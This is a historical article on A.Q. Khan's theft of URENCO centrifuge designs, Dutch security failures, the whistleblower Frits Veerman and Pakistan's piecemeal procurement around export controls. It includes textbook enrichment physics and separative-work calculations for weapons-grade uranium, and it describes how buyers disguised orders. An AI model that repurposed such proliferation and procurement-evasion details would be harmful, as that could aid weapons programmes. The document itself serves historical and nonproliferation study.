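# The A.Q. Khan network and the spread of secret nuclear designs

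## How uranium centrifuges work and why their designs were secret

Abdul Qadeer Khan (1936–2021), a Pakistani metallurgist, obtained secret European designs for gas centrifuges while working for a Dutch engineering contractor between 1972 and 1975. Gas centrifuges enrich uranium for reactors and bombs. Pakistan built its nuclear weapons programme partly on those designs. Khan and a loose group of businessmen, engineers and firms, known as the A.Q. Khan network, later sold centrifuges, parts and drawings to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya also received drawings of a bomb. The trade became public in late 2003 and early 2004, after Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya and Khan confessed on Pakistani television.

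The dates below, up to 2004, follow Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005). Laufer warns that many details of the sales remain uncertain.

- May 1972: Khan starts work at FDO, a contractor to the Dutch partner in URENCO, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company.
- 1974: India tests a nuclear device in May. In September Khan offers his services to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto.
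- December 1975: Khan leaves for Pakistan with copied drawings and the names of nearly 100 suppliers.
- July 1976: Khan founds the enrichment laboratory that later becomes Khan Research Laboratories (KRL).
- April 1978: the laboratory enriches uranium for the first time, at Kahuta.
- About 1987: Khan makes a centrifuge deal with Iran.
- 1997: deliveries to Libya begin, and probably deliveries to North Korea at around the same time.
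- October 2003: Western governments intercept the cargo ship BBC China on its way to Libya. In December Libya renounces its weapons programme.
- February 2004: Khan confesses. President Pervez Musharraf pardons him, and house arrest follows.
- October 2021: Khan dies in Islamabad.

### Isotopes, gas and cascades

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two isotopes, forms of the element whose atoms differ only in their number of neutrons. About 99.3% is uranium-238 and about 0.7% is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235. An ordinary power reactor needs fuel with a few per cent, while bomb designers want about 90%.

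Uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave alike in chemical reactions, so no reagent will separate them. Enrichment plants instead use uranium hexafluoride (UF6), a compound that becomes a gas when gently heated, and sort its molecules by mass. A UF6 molecule containing uranium-235 is less than 1% lighter than one containing uranium-238.

A gas centrifuge separates uranium isotopes by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas (UF6) in a rotor, a thin-walled upright cylinder that turns at very high speed in a vacuum. The gas enters along the axis, and the rotation throws the heavier molecules towards the wall a little more than the lighter ones. A slow circulation along the length of the rotor repeats this small separation until the gas at one end holds slightly more uranium-235 than the gas at the other. Separate pipes draw off the enriched and depleted gas. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic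 Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012), a collection of declassified American documents, compares this to a dairy separator parting cream from milk. The principle is similar, but a single centrifuge changes the mixture only slightly.

Engineers pipe many centrifuges together in stages to form a cascade. Enriched gas goes forward to the next stage, and depleted gas goes back to the previous one. Engineers can add machines to a stage to produce more material, or add stages to enrich it further. Running a cascade is a separate problem from running a single centrifuge. In February 1960, analysts at Union Carbide, the company that managed the Oak Ridge nuclear laboratory for the US government, knew of nobody who had operated even two connected centrifuges.

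### Separative work

A kilogram of uranium at 90% costs far more effort than a kilogram at 3%, so weight alone is a poor measure of what a plant can do. Engineers use the separative work unit (SWU) instead. It has the dimensions of mass, and course notes from MIT treat the cost of an enrichment job as directly proportional to it. The definition starts from a "value function":

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

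Here x is the fraction of uranium-235. V is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises as the material approaches purity in either isotope. This function is used because it makes the value a given centrifuge adds per year roughly the same whether it handles natural uranium or nearly finished bomb material, so the machine can be rated with a single number.

Separative work is the total value of what comes out of the plant minus the value of what went in. In the form that ENEA, the Italian energy research agency, gives in a technical note:

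SWU = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f)

P is the mass of the product in kilograms, and p is the fraction of it that is uranium-235. T and t are the same quantities for the depleted leftovers, or tails, and F and f are those for the feed. No uranium is lost, so F = P + T for the total mass and F·f = P·p + T·t for the uranium-235.

Making 1 kg of 90% uranium from natural uranium at 0.711%, with tails of 0.3%, requires about 218 kg of feed and leaves 217 kg of tails, according to the two balances. With V(0.9) = 1.758, V(0.003) = 5.771 and V(0.00711) = 4.869, the work is 1.758 + (217.2 × 5.771) − (218.2 × 4.869), or about 193 SWU. The figures for other products from the same feed, with the same tails, are as follows.

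| Product | Natural uranium needed | Separative work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kg at 3% (reactor fuel) | 6.6 kg | 3.4 SWU |
| 1 kg at 90% | 218 kg | about 190 SWU |
| 25 kg at 90% | 5.5 tonnes | about 4,800 SWU |
| 27.8 kg at 90% | 6.1 tonnes | about 5,400 SWU |

The last row is the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which the agency thinks a state might make one bomb. VCDNP's *HALEU Some Safeguards Implications* (2024) gives this quantity as 25 kg of uranium-235, or about 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90%.

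If a state has 10,000 centrifuges that each supply 5 SWU a year, together they supply 50,000 SWU, enough to produce about 260 kg of 90% enriched uranium, or nine significant quantities, every year. Actual output would be lower because machines crash and cascades waste some of their work. Five SWU is also at the top of the range for the designs in question. *Tracking the technology*, a trade-press history of the centrifuge from Nuclear Engineering International, gives an estimate of 2 to 5 SWU a year for the machines whose documents Khan saw. At 2 SWU each, 10,000 centrifuges would still yield about 100 kg a year.

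Permitting reactor fuel while forbidding bombs is difficult because a civilian enrichment plant does more than half the work of making bomb material. Of the 193 SWU needed to produce a kilogram of 90% enriched uranium, about 114 go into enriching natural uranium to 3%. American officials understood this early. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) reproduces a closed congressional briefing from August 1960 in which George Kolstad of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) described a cascade of 10,000 centrifuges. He said it could make reactor fuel, or bomb material after "changing the plumbing".

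### The machines and their names

The makers of the relevant European centrifuges called the two German designs G-1 and G-2 and the Dutch ones CNOR and SNOR. Pakistan's first two types are the P-1, which has an aluminium rotor, and the P-2, which has a rotor made of maraging steel, a very strong alloy that allows higher speeds. The IAEA calls the P-1 and P-2 machines it found in Libya L-1 and L-2. Iran's copy of the P-1 is the IR-1.

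The P-2 is usually traced to the G-2, but the origin of the P-1 is less clear. Laufer traces it to the G-1, and experts close to URENCO gave Nuclear Engineering International a similar account, describing a simple rotor without flexible joints. But the magazine also reports that a Dutch government investigation concluded that Pakistan had copied the Dutch CNOR/SNOR machine. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, describes the stolen design as a rotor of several sections joined by bellows, which fits the Dutch machine but not the G-1. A Dutch origin therefore looks more likely. This matters for what followed because a jointed rotor is harder to build than a single tube.

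### What a programme needs besides drawings

A workshop that has the drawings still needs high-strength aluminium or maraging steel, which few companies produce, and machine tools that can shape the metal. It also needs bearings, magnets, vacuum pumps and inverters (the electrical units that control the motors). By Laufer's figures, a P-2 centrifuge has around 100 parts, so the 10,000 machines that Libya later ordered required about a million parts.

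A finished cascade needs a supply of UF6, which has to be made in a separate chemical plant. The hypothetical enrichment plant above would need about 57 tonnes of natural uranium converted to UF6 each year. After enrichment, the uranium must be turned into metal, and making a weapon from it requires a working design. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, adds physicists, chemists, computing power, money, a place to test and institutions able to manage a large construction project, and says even that list is incomplete.

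Dennis writes about tacit knowledge, which is harder to put on a list. It is skill that people gain by practice and that drawings and manuals do not carry. A drawing may specify a material without giving the reason for the choice or showing which substitutes would fail. Montgomery argues that Khan's drawings were incomplete and partly wrong, and that they came without the designers' reasons for their materials and dimensions.

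Brazil had already shown that a country could own centrifuges without learning how to make them. It tried to buy three laboratory centrifuges from a West German firm in 1954. The occupation authorities refused at American urging, but Brazil got the machines a few years later. At the 1960 briefing, Senator Albert Gore Sr. asked whether Brazil was incapable of reproducing something it had bought. Charles Marshall, the AEC's director of classification, said yes and told the committee that the Brazilians did not know how to make centrifuges.

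The stolen designs may have slowed Pakistan down. Montgomery cites an estimate by the physicist R. Scott Kemp that Pakistan's eventual centrifuge took six years to complete, against an average of two years for national programmes that developed a simpler, single-section machine themselves. If those countries had better workshops than Pakistan, that would explain part of the four-year gap. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, also argues that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help.

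In 1964 analysts at the American company Union Carbide sorted countries into three classes by industrial ability and used Pakistan as an example of the weakest. They judged that countries in that class could not develop centrifuges by themselves. With technical advisers, knowledge of American developments and imported equipment, such countries would need about nine years to build a small plant able to make enough uranium-235 for a bomb. Khan returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975, and according to Laufer, Pakistan first had enough enriched uranium for a bomb in the mid-1980s. That is close to the forecast, though Pakistan relied on European designs and suppliers instead of American ones.

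### Gernot Zippe

The skill to build centrifuges can also spread without drawings. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist, spent the decade after the Second World War in Soviet captivity, much of it working on centrifuge rotors under the German physicist Max Steenbeck. American centrifuges had kept breaking down during the war, and the Manhattan Project, the US bomb programme, had dropped them. Steenbeck's group got theirs to run reliably. *Zippe’s Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012), which draws on Kemp's historical research, attributes this success to a few changes in how the rotor sits and turns. Wellerstein writes that the changes were clever but used no special materials and mostly relied on engineering from around 1900.

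The Soviets released Zippe in 1956 and kept his notes. The AEC brought him to Washington in early 1957 for a full briefing on the Soviet work, then recruited him to reproduce it at the University of Virginia, which he did from memory between 1958 and 1960. His progress reports, with diagrams and photographs, seem to have been unclassified. Russian accounts give Zippe a smaller part in the original invention and credit much of it to Steenbeck and the Soviet engineers Isaac Kikoin and Evgeni Kamenev. If they are right, the episode is more worrying, because someone who was not the chief designer still remembered enough to reproduce a working design in another country.

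Others quickly learned from him. The AEC paid Union Carbide to build a faster machine based on the Soviet design and to connect several into a cascade. According to the National Security Archive, which cites Kemp's research, a team of no more than 15 people learned to make every component in-house and had a cascade working within 15 months.

### The protections of the 1970s

Zippe's machine alarmed Washington because a state could hide it so easily. The established method, gaseous diffusion, pushed UF6 through porous barriers in enormous plants that drew hundreds or even thousands of megawatts. Union Carbide's 1960 study estimated that a small centrifuge plant would need four megawatts and a modest building. The following year, an Oak Ridge chemist wrote that the chances of finding such a plant were "very poor" if its builders meant to hide it. Meanwhile, West German and Dutch researchers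 were openly developing centrifuges for commercial reasons.

In July 1960 American officials visited Bonn, The Hague and London to ask the governments there to keep centrifuge research secret. Britain had already classified its own work. West Germany agreed that autumn and the Netherlands in early 1961, under an unwritten understanding that officials later called a "gentlemen's agreement". The Germans worried that secret nuclear research would look like a bomb programme, which a treaty forbade them to have. Wilhelm Groth, the scientist Brazil had approached, thought the measure came a bit late. American officials partly agreed, and one told Congress, "What we are trying to classify are any further developments." John McCone, the AEC's chairman, conceded that control might be almost impossible but thought it worth trying. Jacob Kistemaker, the head of the Dutch project, gave the best argument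 for secrecy. He said German scientists had published a good deal of theory but not the practical know-how, which might be the part worth guarding. The United States guarded its own know-how closely, and by the end of 1966 no more than about 600 Americans had ever held a clearance for centrifuge work, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion.

Commercial ambition, however, then led Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to collaborate on centrifuges. On 4 March 1970 they signed the Treaty of Almelo, which led to the founding of URENCO the next year. The treaty, published by Her Majesty's Stationery Office in *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (1971), commits the three governments to joint companies that build and run centrifuge plants. Article V binds them to common rules on secrecy. Article VI requires them to ensure that nothing from the collaboration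 helps a state without nuclear weapons to acquire them. A committee with one member from each government had to agree unanimously before information or equipment could leave the three countries.

The three governments signed an interim security agreement the same day. Its text, published in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad as *Interim-Overeenkomst tussen het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden, de Bondsrepubliek Duitsland* (1970), let a visitor from a partner country enter a restricted area only with a matching clearance from their own country and advance written accreditation naming the highest grade of secret they might see. Each government applied its own rules to everyone else. Khan, who worked for a Dutch contractor, entered the Almelo plant within a week of starting work, without clearance for it.

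The wider system of nuclear controls mainly covered materials and equipment. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force from March 1970, recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards, the inspections and bookkeeping by which the agency checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The accounts cover uranium and plutonium, so they do not show when a drawing is missing. Pakistan never joined the treaty, so the IAEA could inspect only the Pakistani sites covered by separate agreements.

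The treaty also forbids its members to export nuclear material, or equipment made specially for processing it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply to the material. To specify what the rule covered, a committee of supplier states under the Swiss official Claude Zangger published a list of such items in 1974. It is known as the "trigger list" because an order for anything on it triggers the demand for safeguards. India's test that May used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and it led a second group of exporters, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, to publish stricter guidelines in 1978. The early lists covered equipment "especially designed or prepared" for separating uranium isotopes. A vacuum pump or an inverter from an ordinary industrial catalogue did not obviously fit that description, and Pakistan's buyers exploited this gap.

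## How Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, 1972–1975

Most of the evidence about Khan's years in the Netherlands comes from government papers written in 1979, more than three years after he left. In October of that year, the Bos working group, a Dutch interdepartmental body, completed its *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005), usually called the Bos report. Parliament debated an adapted version in 1980 but did not receive the full main text until November 2005, when the economics ministry released it with names blacked out (Ministerie van Economische Zaken, 2005).

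The other main source is a British government file from the same period, which *The Khan Affair* summarises. The file describes another country's failure, and many of its facts presumably came from the Dutch, so agreement between the two records is weaker confirmation than it looks.

### What Khan could see

FDO, an Amsterdam research laboratory that belonged to the engineering group VMF-Stork, hired Khan in May 1972. He had studied metallurgy at Delft, and his job was to research metals for the centrifuge project. Secret work reached him in the ordinary course of the job. Argos' *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie* (2005), a press release from an investigative radio programme, quotes a secret Dutch report written three months before the Bos report. According to that secret report, Khan had been in a position to gather all the centrifuge knowledge FDO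 held.

The British file contains two accounts of Khan's clearance. In one, FDO hired him to work on documents classified up to "secret", but he was cleared only for the lower grade "restricted" and received secret URENCO papers through a misunderstanding. In the other, the Dutch cleared him to "secret" and let him join the project, but a security officer failed to inform the joint committee of the three URENCO governments, which had to approve anyone from a fourth country. The officer had to retire over it. The two accounts may describe different stages of his employment. In both, Khan worked on material that Britain and West Germany had never agreed to show him.

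Khan's most damaging assignment was at URENCO's plant in Almelo, where he spent 16 days translating details of the German centrifuge that the plant was going to produce. Translation was nearly ideal work for a spy because a translator has to read every line and has a good reason to take notes. Khan also spent several days in the "brain box", a restricted building on the site. He had access to the production halls, where people saw him carrying a writing pad.

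Argos quotes the investigators as saying that FDO needed English versions of reports on how certain parts were made, and that Khan offered, unprompted, to have his wife translate them. He took the reports home. Some were classified "confidential", so if his clearance only went up to "restricted", he was not allowed to read those even at work. FDO knew about the arrangement, and its head of personnel later drew up a list of the reports that "Mr or Mrs Khan" had translated.

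In mid-1975 Khan asked Frits Veerman, FDO's technical photographer, to come to his house and photograph centrifuge drawings. Veerman told officials about this the following year, and the Bos report included his account, according to *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (Ministerie van BZK, 2021), an interior ministry inquiry into the state's treatment of him. He also said he had been offered a free ticket to Pakistan more than once. The British file likewise mentions requests for photographs and offers of trips, and refers to staff in the plural.

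Khan was removed from the centrifuge project during 1975 because of security concerns, but FDO did not dismiss him. The police did not arrest him either. According to former prime minister Ruud Lubbers, this was because the CIA had asked the Dutch not to intervene. In December Khan went to Pakistan, apparently on holiday, and did not come back. He formally remained an FDO employee until March 1976.

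From Pakistan, Khan kept asking for more information, writing to former colleagues and approaching others through go-betweens. Stop Wapenhandel's *WOB* indexes the annexes to the Bos report, which include some of the letters. In one, from mid-1977, he asked Veerman for photographs of items that the Dutch classed as state secrets. The requests fit Montgomery's argument that Khan's drawings were incomplete, since with a full set he would have had less reason to take even the small risk of asking. He could still travel to the Netherlands, and officials did not grasp how serious his actions had been until 1979.

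### The safeguards that failed

The joint committee should have been the strongest barrier, because the Treaty of Almelo allowed Britain and West Germany each to refuse a Pakistani citizen access to the project, whatever the Dutch thought of him. But the committee could consider only the names reported to it, and the country that wanted to employ a foreigner was responsible for reporting him, so one officer's omission was enough to keep Khan's name from the committee.

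In the Netherlands, people treated a security clearance as permission to see everything up to its grade. British officials later noticed that the classification rules conflicted with the guidance on nuclear proliferation. Vetting was meant to establish whether someone could be trusted with classified papers, not whether that person's home country might want a bomb. In the mid-1970s, officials may not have seen Pakistan as such a country. *The Khan Affair* concludes that governments should never have relied on clearances to control the spread of nuclear technology.

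FDO's position as a subcontractor made this worse, because the partners' shared rules for visitors did not cover someone who came to Almelo from a Dutch firm. At FDO the security inspector was also the head of personnel. According to Kernenergie in Nederland, an archive on Dutch nuclear history, it emerged in 1987 that two Czech trainees who arrived at FDO in 1968 might also have had access to all of the secret centrifuge research. If this is true, FDO did more than overlook the risk from Pakistan, since Czechoslovakia belonged to the Soviet bloc, the most obvious concern for Western vetting officers during the Cold War.

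Nobody re-examined Khan after India's nuclear test in May 1974. The test gave Pakistan a strong reason to want a bomb, and it gave Khan, a Pakistani engineer with access to centrifuge designs, a reason to consider their value to his country. Western governments responded by tightening export rules, but they did not review the people who already worked on sensitive technology.

In January 2006 Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, the economics minister, admitted mistakes to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, but asked members to judge them by the standards of the time. He said that centrifuge technology had not been secret until the early 1970s and that nobody had regarded it as a proliferation threat. This is incorrect, because the Dutch had classified the research in 1961 in response to American worries about proliferation.

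*The Khan Affair* calls the Dutch security failure "absolute, systematic, and consequential". Little in the Dutch record supports a milder judgment. The British did have an interest in a harsh one, because the partners shared the technology and only the Dutch had lost it.

### Whether Khan came as a spy

Khan may have taken the job at FDO to steal centrifuge designs, or he may have decided to steal them after he started there. The British file supports the second version. According to the file, there were no grounds for thinking that he collected information for Pakistan between 1972 and 1974, and he seems to have been given secret work because of his employer's mistakes.

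This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because no one was watching Khan in those years. The investigators of 1979 had to reconstruct his behaviour from memories and old paperwork, and some of the best witnesses were out of reach. Minutes of the BVD (1979), the Dutch domestic security service, record that its officers tried to interview Khan's wife that summer, but she had already left. They had a long talk with his brother but learned almost nothing new. Khan's visit to Almelo in his first week also looks suspicious, though an employer as careless as FDO could easily have sent him there.

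Khan's offer to Prime Minister Bhutto in September 1974, four months after the Indian test, suggests that Pakistan had not planted him in 1972, since a planted agent would hardly have needed to introduce himself. The known attempts to obtain photographs also date from 1975 or later. Histories of the affair usually place Khan's 16 days at Almelo in the autumn of 1974. If they are right, FDO gave him the German documents within weeks of his offer to Bhutto.

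Khan probably decided to spy after India's nuclear test in May 1974. If so, stricter vetting in 1972 would not have caught him, because there was nothing yet to find. A second check in late 1974 might have. The joint committee could have kept him out at any point, because it would have based its decision on his nationality and not on a guess about his intentions.

### Frits Veerman

Frits Veerman (1944–2021) had trained in precision mechanics and became a photographer because FDO needed someone to record its work. He later said that he took Khan everywhere with him until he realised that things were going the wrong way.

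His early warnings were timid. In 1975 he twice rang VMF-Stork anonymously and told a director's secretary that he suspected a foreign colleague. The interior ministry's lawyers could not establish whether he named Khan. The next year, during a car journey, he told his manager he was surprised that a foreign colleague was handling enrichment information for which he himself had needed a security check. He kept his remarks general because the manager and Khan got on well. At a 2020 hearing, he explained that Khan had studied with some of the managers and that he had expected them to protect one another (the hearing record accompanies Ministerie van BZK's *Beslissing op klacht*). FDO evidently had no way for an employee to report a colleague without going through that colleague's friends.

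Veerman finally made a specific accusation on 9 September 1976, at a meeting with the company's directors and a BVD officer. By his later account, he told them that Khan had taken all the centrifuge knowledge to Pakistan and was building a copy of the Almelo plant there. The government did not open a full investigation until 1979, after the German broadcaster ZDF had reported on Khan, according to *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the ‘Islamic’ nuclear bomb* (2016), a Dutch Socialist Party article that campaigns on Veerman's behalf.

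In the summer of 1977 Veerman showed FDO's management the letter in which Khan asked for photographs. According to Veerman's account in a 1979 BVD report, a director asked him several times to hand over the letter, said it would be dangerous for FDO if the police got hold of it, and suggested burning it. Veerman refused. In October 1977 FDO applied for permission to dismiss him, citing a shortage of work, and he lost his job on 1 July 1978. He found another at a social insurance office. The next year he gave the BVD Khan's original letters and a recording of a telephone call.

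Two official bodies later examined Veerman's dismissal and reached different conclusions. In 1986 the National Ombudsman found it likely that the dismissal had no direct connection with the information Veerman had given the BVD. In July 2020 the Dutch Whistleblowers Authority found it likely that he had lost first his usual duties and then his job because of his reports, as the interior minister, Ollongren (2020), told parliament. The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the ombudsman was judging the security service, while the Authority was judging the employer and had no power to examine the state. The Authority also heard witnesses whom the ombudsman had not, according to the record of the 2020 hearing.

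Other parts of Veerman's story are harder to confirm. He said that the BVD and the police had questioned him about 30 times, but the Dutch interior ministry found records of only three BVD interviews and one with the police. In February 1983 a magistrate summoned him as a witness in the case against Khan, who was convicted later that year and cleared on appeal. Veerman said that ten or twelve men questioned him behind locked doors in an Amsterdam prison, told him his dismissal was his own fault and ordered him to keep quiet. According to the Socialist Party's article, this lasted three days, but Veerman also described it as a single day. No transcript survives, and the criminal file on Khan has disappeared. Dirk van Delft, who wrote a book about the case, found that Veerman's accounts varied and sometimes grew as he retold them, and Veerman's son agreed that his father could exaggerate.

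However, documents confirm the central facts of Veerman's account: the meeting in September 1976, Khan's letter of 1977 and the dismissal. Veerman died in February 2021. In January 2022, the minister praised him for doing his civic duty and expressed deep regret at the consequences for him, in Ministerie van BZK's *Integriteitsbeleid openbaar bestuur en politie* (2022). She refused compensation because she had found no evidence that the state had harmed him.

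Van Delft doubts that the Dutch could have stopped Khan by taking Veerman seriously, though he thinks better work by the BVD might have done it. He is probably right about the drawings, because Veerman's specific accusation came nine months after Khan had left FDO. Veerman told the police in 1980 that he had warned his superiors while Khan was still there, but only the anonymous calls support this. In September 1976, however, Khan was still writing to FDO staff, visiting the Netherlands and buying equipment from Dutch companies, and the government could have tried to stop all three.

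### Which designs he took

The Dutch government has never given a firm account of what Khan took. Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport* quotes the version of the Bos report written for parliament. In it, the working group said it could not prove beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secret centrifuge data or passed them on, but thought it plausible that Pakistan had obtained sensitive knowledge through him and that this had saved it considerable time in setting up a pilot enrichment plant. For years afterwards, ministers maintained that Khan had known only outdated designs.

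In the 2006 debate, Brinkhorst said that Khan had "probably" taken no blueprints, only contacts with URENCO's suppliers and knowledge about them. Farah Karimi, a Green member, objected that the IAEA had reported finding blueprints in Iran that appeared to match the ones Khan had taken. Brinkhorst replied that no indication of stolen blueprints had come to light since 1979.

Brinkhorst's answer is hard to accept. The Bos report itself included Veerman's statement that Khan wanted centrifuge drawings photographed at his home, which means drawings were in Khan's house in mid-1975. According to Laufer's chronology, Khan left with copies. Brinkhorst may have been right in the narrow sense that no originals were missing from FDO's cabinets, but copies are just as useful for building centrifuges. The working group's caution is easier to defend, because it concerned what investigators could prove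 about Khan's intentions, and they could not question him in person.

The other disagreement is about a Dutch centrifuge called the 4M, which in 1979 was the most modern version of the technology. In January 2005 Argos reported that Khan had known this machine too, and that the government had hidden the fact from parliament since 1979. The authors of the secret July 1979 report had written only that Khan "may" have seen 4M drawings. Argos argued that their own annexes removed the doubt. One annex is a handwritten table of the centrifuge assignments FDO gave Khan, sorted by type of machine. Under the 4M it lists:

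- translation into English of several reports on manufacturing methods, from 1975
- research on particular metals
- research for the drive system
- research on welds in the pipes that connect a cascade, with visits from a "Mr Sleebos".

The visitor was Henk Slebos, a Dutch businessman who later became one of Khan's most important suppliers. The table makes it almost certain that Khan had detailed knowledge of parts of the 4M, but it does not show that he saw the complete design, and the translated reports covered only certain components. The charge of concealment seems sound, because the version of the report given to parliament in 1980 did not mention the 4M.

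Argos also made a larger claim, repeated in its programme summary, *Rol Nederland bij ontwikkeling atoombom Midden-Oosten*, that the centrifuges found in Iran and Libya were built on this advanced technology. It relied on the journalist Mark Hibbs, who had compared what the IAEA and American intelligence had learned about the two countries' programmes. He concluded in the trade journal *Nuclear Fuel* that both had received 4M know-how through Pakistan. His conclusion would strengthen the case for a Dutch origin of the P-1, but it is one analyst's interpretation. Khan's work on the 4M at FDO cannot confirm it, because he also had access to the German designs.

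Even if Argos is right on both points, a more advanced design was not necessarily better to steal, because Kemp's estimates suggest a simpler machine might have been quicker to build.

No one disputes that Khan left with knowledge of the companies that made URENCO's parts. Brinkhorst accepted this and told parliament that the details in the Bos report amounted to a kind of shopping list. In *Vaststelling van de begrotingsstaten van het Ministerie van Economische Zaken*, Brinkhorst (2005) released the annexes without the company names, partly because the identity of certain manufacturers was still sensitive, although Khan had been using that information for almost 30 years.

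## How Pakistan bought the parts despite export controls

Pakistan's industry could not build the centrifuges in Khan's drawings, so from 1976 his buyers turned to the suppliers he knew from URENCO. The buyers could order a part from a firm that already made it and say as little as possible about its purpose.

Pakistan was already trying to buy centrifuge parts before Khan left the Netherlands. *Pages 185-186 from FCO 96/1077* (2023), an online archive's summary of British Foreign Office papers, describes a Pakistani approach in 1975 to Emerson, an electrical company in Swindon. Pakistan wanted inverters, which control centrifuge motors. Dutch officials mentioned the approach that October on the margins of a URENCO security meeting, but neither they nor the Germans proposed further action. This was reasonable, since the model was unclassified, inverters had many ordinary uses, and Pakistan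 did not yet count as a "sensitive" country. But FDO, Khan's employer, took him off centrifuge work that same year because of security concerns, and there is no sign that anyone connected the two facts.

### Buying in pieces

Pakistan bought its centrifuges one part at a time because the trigger list left out parts that looked like ordinary industrial goods. According to the U.S. State Department's *US-Dutch Bilateral on Pakistan Nuclear Program* (1979), Dutch officials told American visitors in February 1979 that Pakistani buyers had approached Dutch firms in late 1976 and early 1977. The buyers had asked for rotor discs, end pieces, vacuum valves, pumps, a machine for etching bearings and a single centrifuge for laboratory use. The officials said no Dutch firm had helped. The Americans had information that Pakistan eventually obtained the patterns for etching bearings from a Swiss company.

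Pakistan's purchasing arm was the Special Works Organisation. Scientists and army officers also bought equipment while posted abroad as diplomats, according to The Nation's *Pakistan's Bomb*. Other orders went through intermediaries, who bought goods for a hidden customer. *Project Butter Factory* (Slijper, 2007) traces one such chain from 1981. The Dutch electronics company Philips sold equipment worth 800,000 guilders to OPAK Intertrade, a Swiss letterbox company that Khan's friend Henk Slebos had set up through a tax adviser in Zurich. OPAK sold it on to PAK Chemical in Islamabad, a cover name for Khan's project. The adviser then created another company in London, which gave later shipments a British destination on paper.

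FDO also did business openly with the Special Works Organisation. Khan arranged trips to Pakistan for FDO's sales manager in 1976, 1977 and 1979, and the manager later said he had consulted the BVD before and after each one. In 1979 FDO received Pakistani orders for vacuum and measuring equipment worth 1.3 million guilders. The visits gave the BVD information and kept Pakistan in touch with a company that knew what a centrifuge laboratory needed.

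Arms Control Wonk's *The A.Q. Khan network* cites the journalist Mark Hibbs, who reported that after the late 1970s Khan's laboratory, KRL, also hid prohibited centrifuge components in large orders for "junk". KRL hoped either to disguise the sensitive item or to overwhelm the officials who had to check the order. A buyer has little reason to pay for junk while open orders still work, so the practice is some evidence that export controls had begun to make buying harder.

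### Emerson's inverters

British officials first learned of Pakistan's enrichment programme from a businessman, according to government files used in *The United Kingdom, the United States, and Nuclear Proliferation in South Asia* (Craig, 2014). In late 1976 TEAM Industries, a West German consultancy working for a state ordnance factory in Rawalpindi, asked Emerson for about £400,000 worth of inverters. Emerson had sold similar units to British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), the state company that ran Britain's own centrifuges, and its managing director, E. S. Harris, suspected that these were also for centrifuges. He told BNFL, which alerted the Department of Energy and agreed that the specification fitted only centrifuges.

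James could do little about the order. British law required an export licence only for goods on an official list, which did not include inverters. The Department of Trade expected a revised list to cover them within two or three months. Denis Fakley at the Ministry of Defence thought the affair might be "wholly innocent", and James himself worried about looking silly if the inverters turned out to be for a paper mill. During 1977 Emerson sent small shipments to Rawalpindi.

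By July 1978 the law covered equipment "specially designed" for centrifuge plants, as the energy secretary, Tony Benn, told parliament. Emerson's inverters still needed no licence because, according to *Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113* (2023), the patented features of their design were not specific to centrifuges. BNFL may well have been right about what the customer wanted the inverters for, but the need for a licence depended on what they had been designed to do.

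The second order was already under way. In March 1978 Weargate, a supply agent acting for Pakistan, asked Emerson for inverters worth £2 million, supposedly for a textile mill. (A news report summarised in *Page 130 from FCO 372113* (2023) later put the contract at £1.25 million for 12 large units.) The story was plausible because makers of synthetic fibres also used such inverters, as Atal Bihari Vajpayee, India's foreign minister, confirmed to the Rajya Sabha (1978), the upper house of India's parliament. But Kit Burdess, a diplomat at the British embassy in Islamabad, knew the factory Pakistan had named, and it had no means of spinning cloth.

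Harris reported this enquiry as well, but Burdess advised against blocking the sale at that point because a refusal might push Pakistan into more secretive methods. The Foreign Office asked Washington for its view and got little help because the State Department doubted the quality of the evidence. Emerson won the contract and started production.

In July 1978 Frank Allaun, a Labour member of parliament and anti-nuclear campaigner, began asking ministers about the sales. He never revealed his source. Khan wrote to a friend that a German supplier had informed a Labour politician out of spite after failing to win an order. Craig cites an earlier history of the affair that also traces the leak to Germany, to a disillusioned purchasing agent.

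Officials disagreed about whether a ban would achieve anything. *Page 159 from FCO 372113* (2023) summarises a letter objecting that several countries made inverters, that civilian buyers used them widely and that a ban might only delay Pakistan. Pakistan also had similar units from the earlier contract, engineers who could repair them and enough information to have copies made. The Foreign Office accepted much of this. According to *Pages 75-80 from FCO 372113* (2023), it thought delay might be the best outcome available.

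Ministers decided that delay was worthwhile, and the foreign secretary, David Owen, said exporters would have to bear the cost. Craig points out that this cost was a few million pounds, and that the same government would not give up a sale of Jaguar strike aircraft to India worth about £1 billion, although Washington argued that the sale would push Pakistan further towards a bomb.

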